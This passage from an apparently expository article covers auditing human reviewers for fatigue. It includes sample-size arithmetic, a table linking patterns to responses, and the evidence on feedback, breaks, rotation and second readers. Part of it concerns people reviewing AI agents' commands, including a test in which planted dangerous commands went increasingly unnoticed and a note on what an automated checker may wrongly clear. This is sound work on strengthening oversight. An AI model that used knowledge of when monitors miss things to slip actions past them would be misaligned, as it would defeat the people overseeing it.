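For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 targets in each half. If 1% of items are targets, the team needs about 29,000 items per half, or 58,000 in total. Ten reviewers who each check 200 items a day would take 29 working days. If one item in 1,000 is a target, the same reviewers would take more than a year.

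Most projects are far smaller. One with 2,000 items would have about 20 targets, ten in each half, and would detect this decline less than one time in ten. Finding no sign of fatigue in such a project is therefore almost no evidence that its reviewers did not decline.

The same formula gives the CO-OPS protocol's figure of about 501,000 women per group for detecting a rise from 7.8 to 8.3 cancers per 1,000. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then added about 9% because women in the same batch are slightly alike. They multiplied the figure by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of women in a batch and ρ measures how alike they are.

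For an audit of reviewers, 290 targets per half is optimistic, partly because it assumes that the average hit rate differs by 10 points between the halves. If the decline is steady, that means a fall of about 20 points from the first item to the last. A steady fall from 80% to 70% over the session produces a gap of only 5 points between the halves, and detecting it takes about 1,170 targets per half. Using each target's exact position in a regression would reduce that number by about a quarter.

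Reviewers also differ in how much they decline. Suppose ten reviewers have true declines that vary around 10 points with a standard deviation of 10. With 290 targets per half, this variation lowers the power from 80% to roughly 50%. Restoring it would take about 1,350 targets per half with ten reviewers, but about 480 with twenty. Recruiting more reviewers is therefore a better use of money than giving the same people more items.

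Steep declines are easier to find. Detecting a drop like the one in Anthropic's test, from 17% to 5%, takes about 100 dangerous commands early in sessions and 100 late. With one planted command per session, that still means 200 sessions.

A team that can't reach these numbers can raise the share of targets to 25%, which reduces the work to 1,160 items per half, but reviewers will probably flag items more readily than they do in live work. It can also measure something more common than hits. The CO-OPS protocol kept disagreements between readers as a fallback for this reason, and the 2012 study found its change in recalls using only existing logs. Such figures can show that behaviour has changed, but not whether reviewers are missing more targets.

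False alarms take less work to count than hits. When targets are rare, nearly every item is harmless, so the team can estimate the false-alarm rate by checking only the items that reviewers flagged and dividing the mistaken flags by the total number of items reviewed. Detecting a fall in this rate from 5% to 3% takes about 1,500 items per half, but the team would need to check only about 75 from the first half and 45 from the second.

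If the audit finds no decline, the team should report how large a decline it could have missed. Suppose reviewers find 80% of 290 targets in each half. The margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points either way, so a fall of 5 points is still quite possible.

### From pattern to response

| Pattern | What it points to | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Hits and false alarms both fall | A higher threshold | Restate when to flag, give periodic feedback, or make targets more frequent |
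| Hits fall and false alarms rise | Poorer discrimination | Shorten sessions, add breaks and slow the pace |
| Hits are low from the first item | Rarity, training or task design | Retest with frequent targets, then check what reviewers know and what the screen shows |
| Hidden repeats get different labels, mostly in one direction | Drift | Clarify the rule and relabel the affected items |
| Hits fall and false alarms were near zero from the start | Either a higher threshold or poorer discrimination | Add harmless items that look suspicious and repeat the audit |

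The last row follows from the floor effect that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe. Lapses can also produce the pattern in the first row. Planting a few obvious targets helps distinguish lapses from a stricter standard of evidence, because a reviewer who is only being stricter should still catch them.

A hit rate that is low from the start is the pattern most often mistaken for fatigue. If reviewers do much better when half of the items are targets, the likely cause is that targets are normally rare. If they still miss targets but recognise them once someone points them out, they need training or a clearer display. If the prompt never contained the information they needed, no change to the review schedule will help.

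### What each response costs

Periodic feedback has some of the best experimental support. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did 900 quick trials in 18 minutes. Discrimination fell by 1.09 standardised units without feedback and by 0.40 with it, and the feedback group's threshold also rose less. Trials that last about a second differ greatly from code review, but an audit already produces the scores, so sharing them with reviewers afterwards takes little extra effort.

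Breaks help, but only briefly. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, people responded faster immediately after a 15-minute rest, but the benefit had gone by the end of the session. An earlier study by the same group found no significant benefit from five minutes. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers' attention improved for only about the first half-hour after a break. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples and found that short breaks between tasks made people feel somewhat livelier and less tired, but did not significantly improve performance overall. Ten minutes off in every hour takes up a sixth of the working day, which is a lot of time to give up for an effect the team hasn't measured.

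Regularly rotating reviewers has weaker support. The airport study that compared 20-minute turns with sessions of up to an hour found no difference in detection, and *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* adds that screeners felt more engaged when they could decide when to stop. The airport study appears to have involved only 22 screeners, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Rotation also requires more trained people, and whoever takes over an agent's session has to learn what the agent has already done.

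The case for a second reader is much stronger, although it has little to do with fatigue. On average, each Norwegian radiologist missed 12.6% of the cancers that the pair detected, so about a quarter of those cancers were flagged by only one of the two. A second reader doubles the reading time and creates disagreements that someone has to settle. In the English trial, readers disagreed on 3.5% of women. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 centres gave those cases to a third reader and 33 to a group of two or more. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that Norway's radiologists spent 6.5 person-years reading 247,122 examinations in 2024. The second reading probably took about three of those person-years.

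Giving each reviewer fewer items is the obvious way to reduce overwork, but if each person handles a quarter fewer, the team needs a third more people to check the same number of items. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that radiologists make more major errors on longer and busier shifts. The evidence is observational, though, and busy shifts may also bring harder cases.

An automated first pass can help more than any change to the schedule if the checker is good. Anthropic's checker caught far more of the planted commands than its testers did. But people may never see what the checker wrongly clears. The checker also changes the mix of items reviewers see. If it clears harmless items, targets become more common among the rest, which should help reviewers find them. If it blocks the obvious dangers, the remaining targets are rarer and harder to spot, and reviewers' hit rate may fall even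 if they are no more tired than before. A team that adds a checker should therefore repeat the audit, planting some items before the checker and others after it, to find out whether the checker or the reviewers are missing them.
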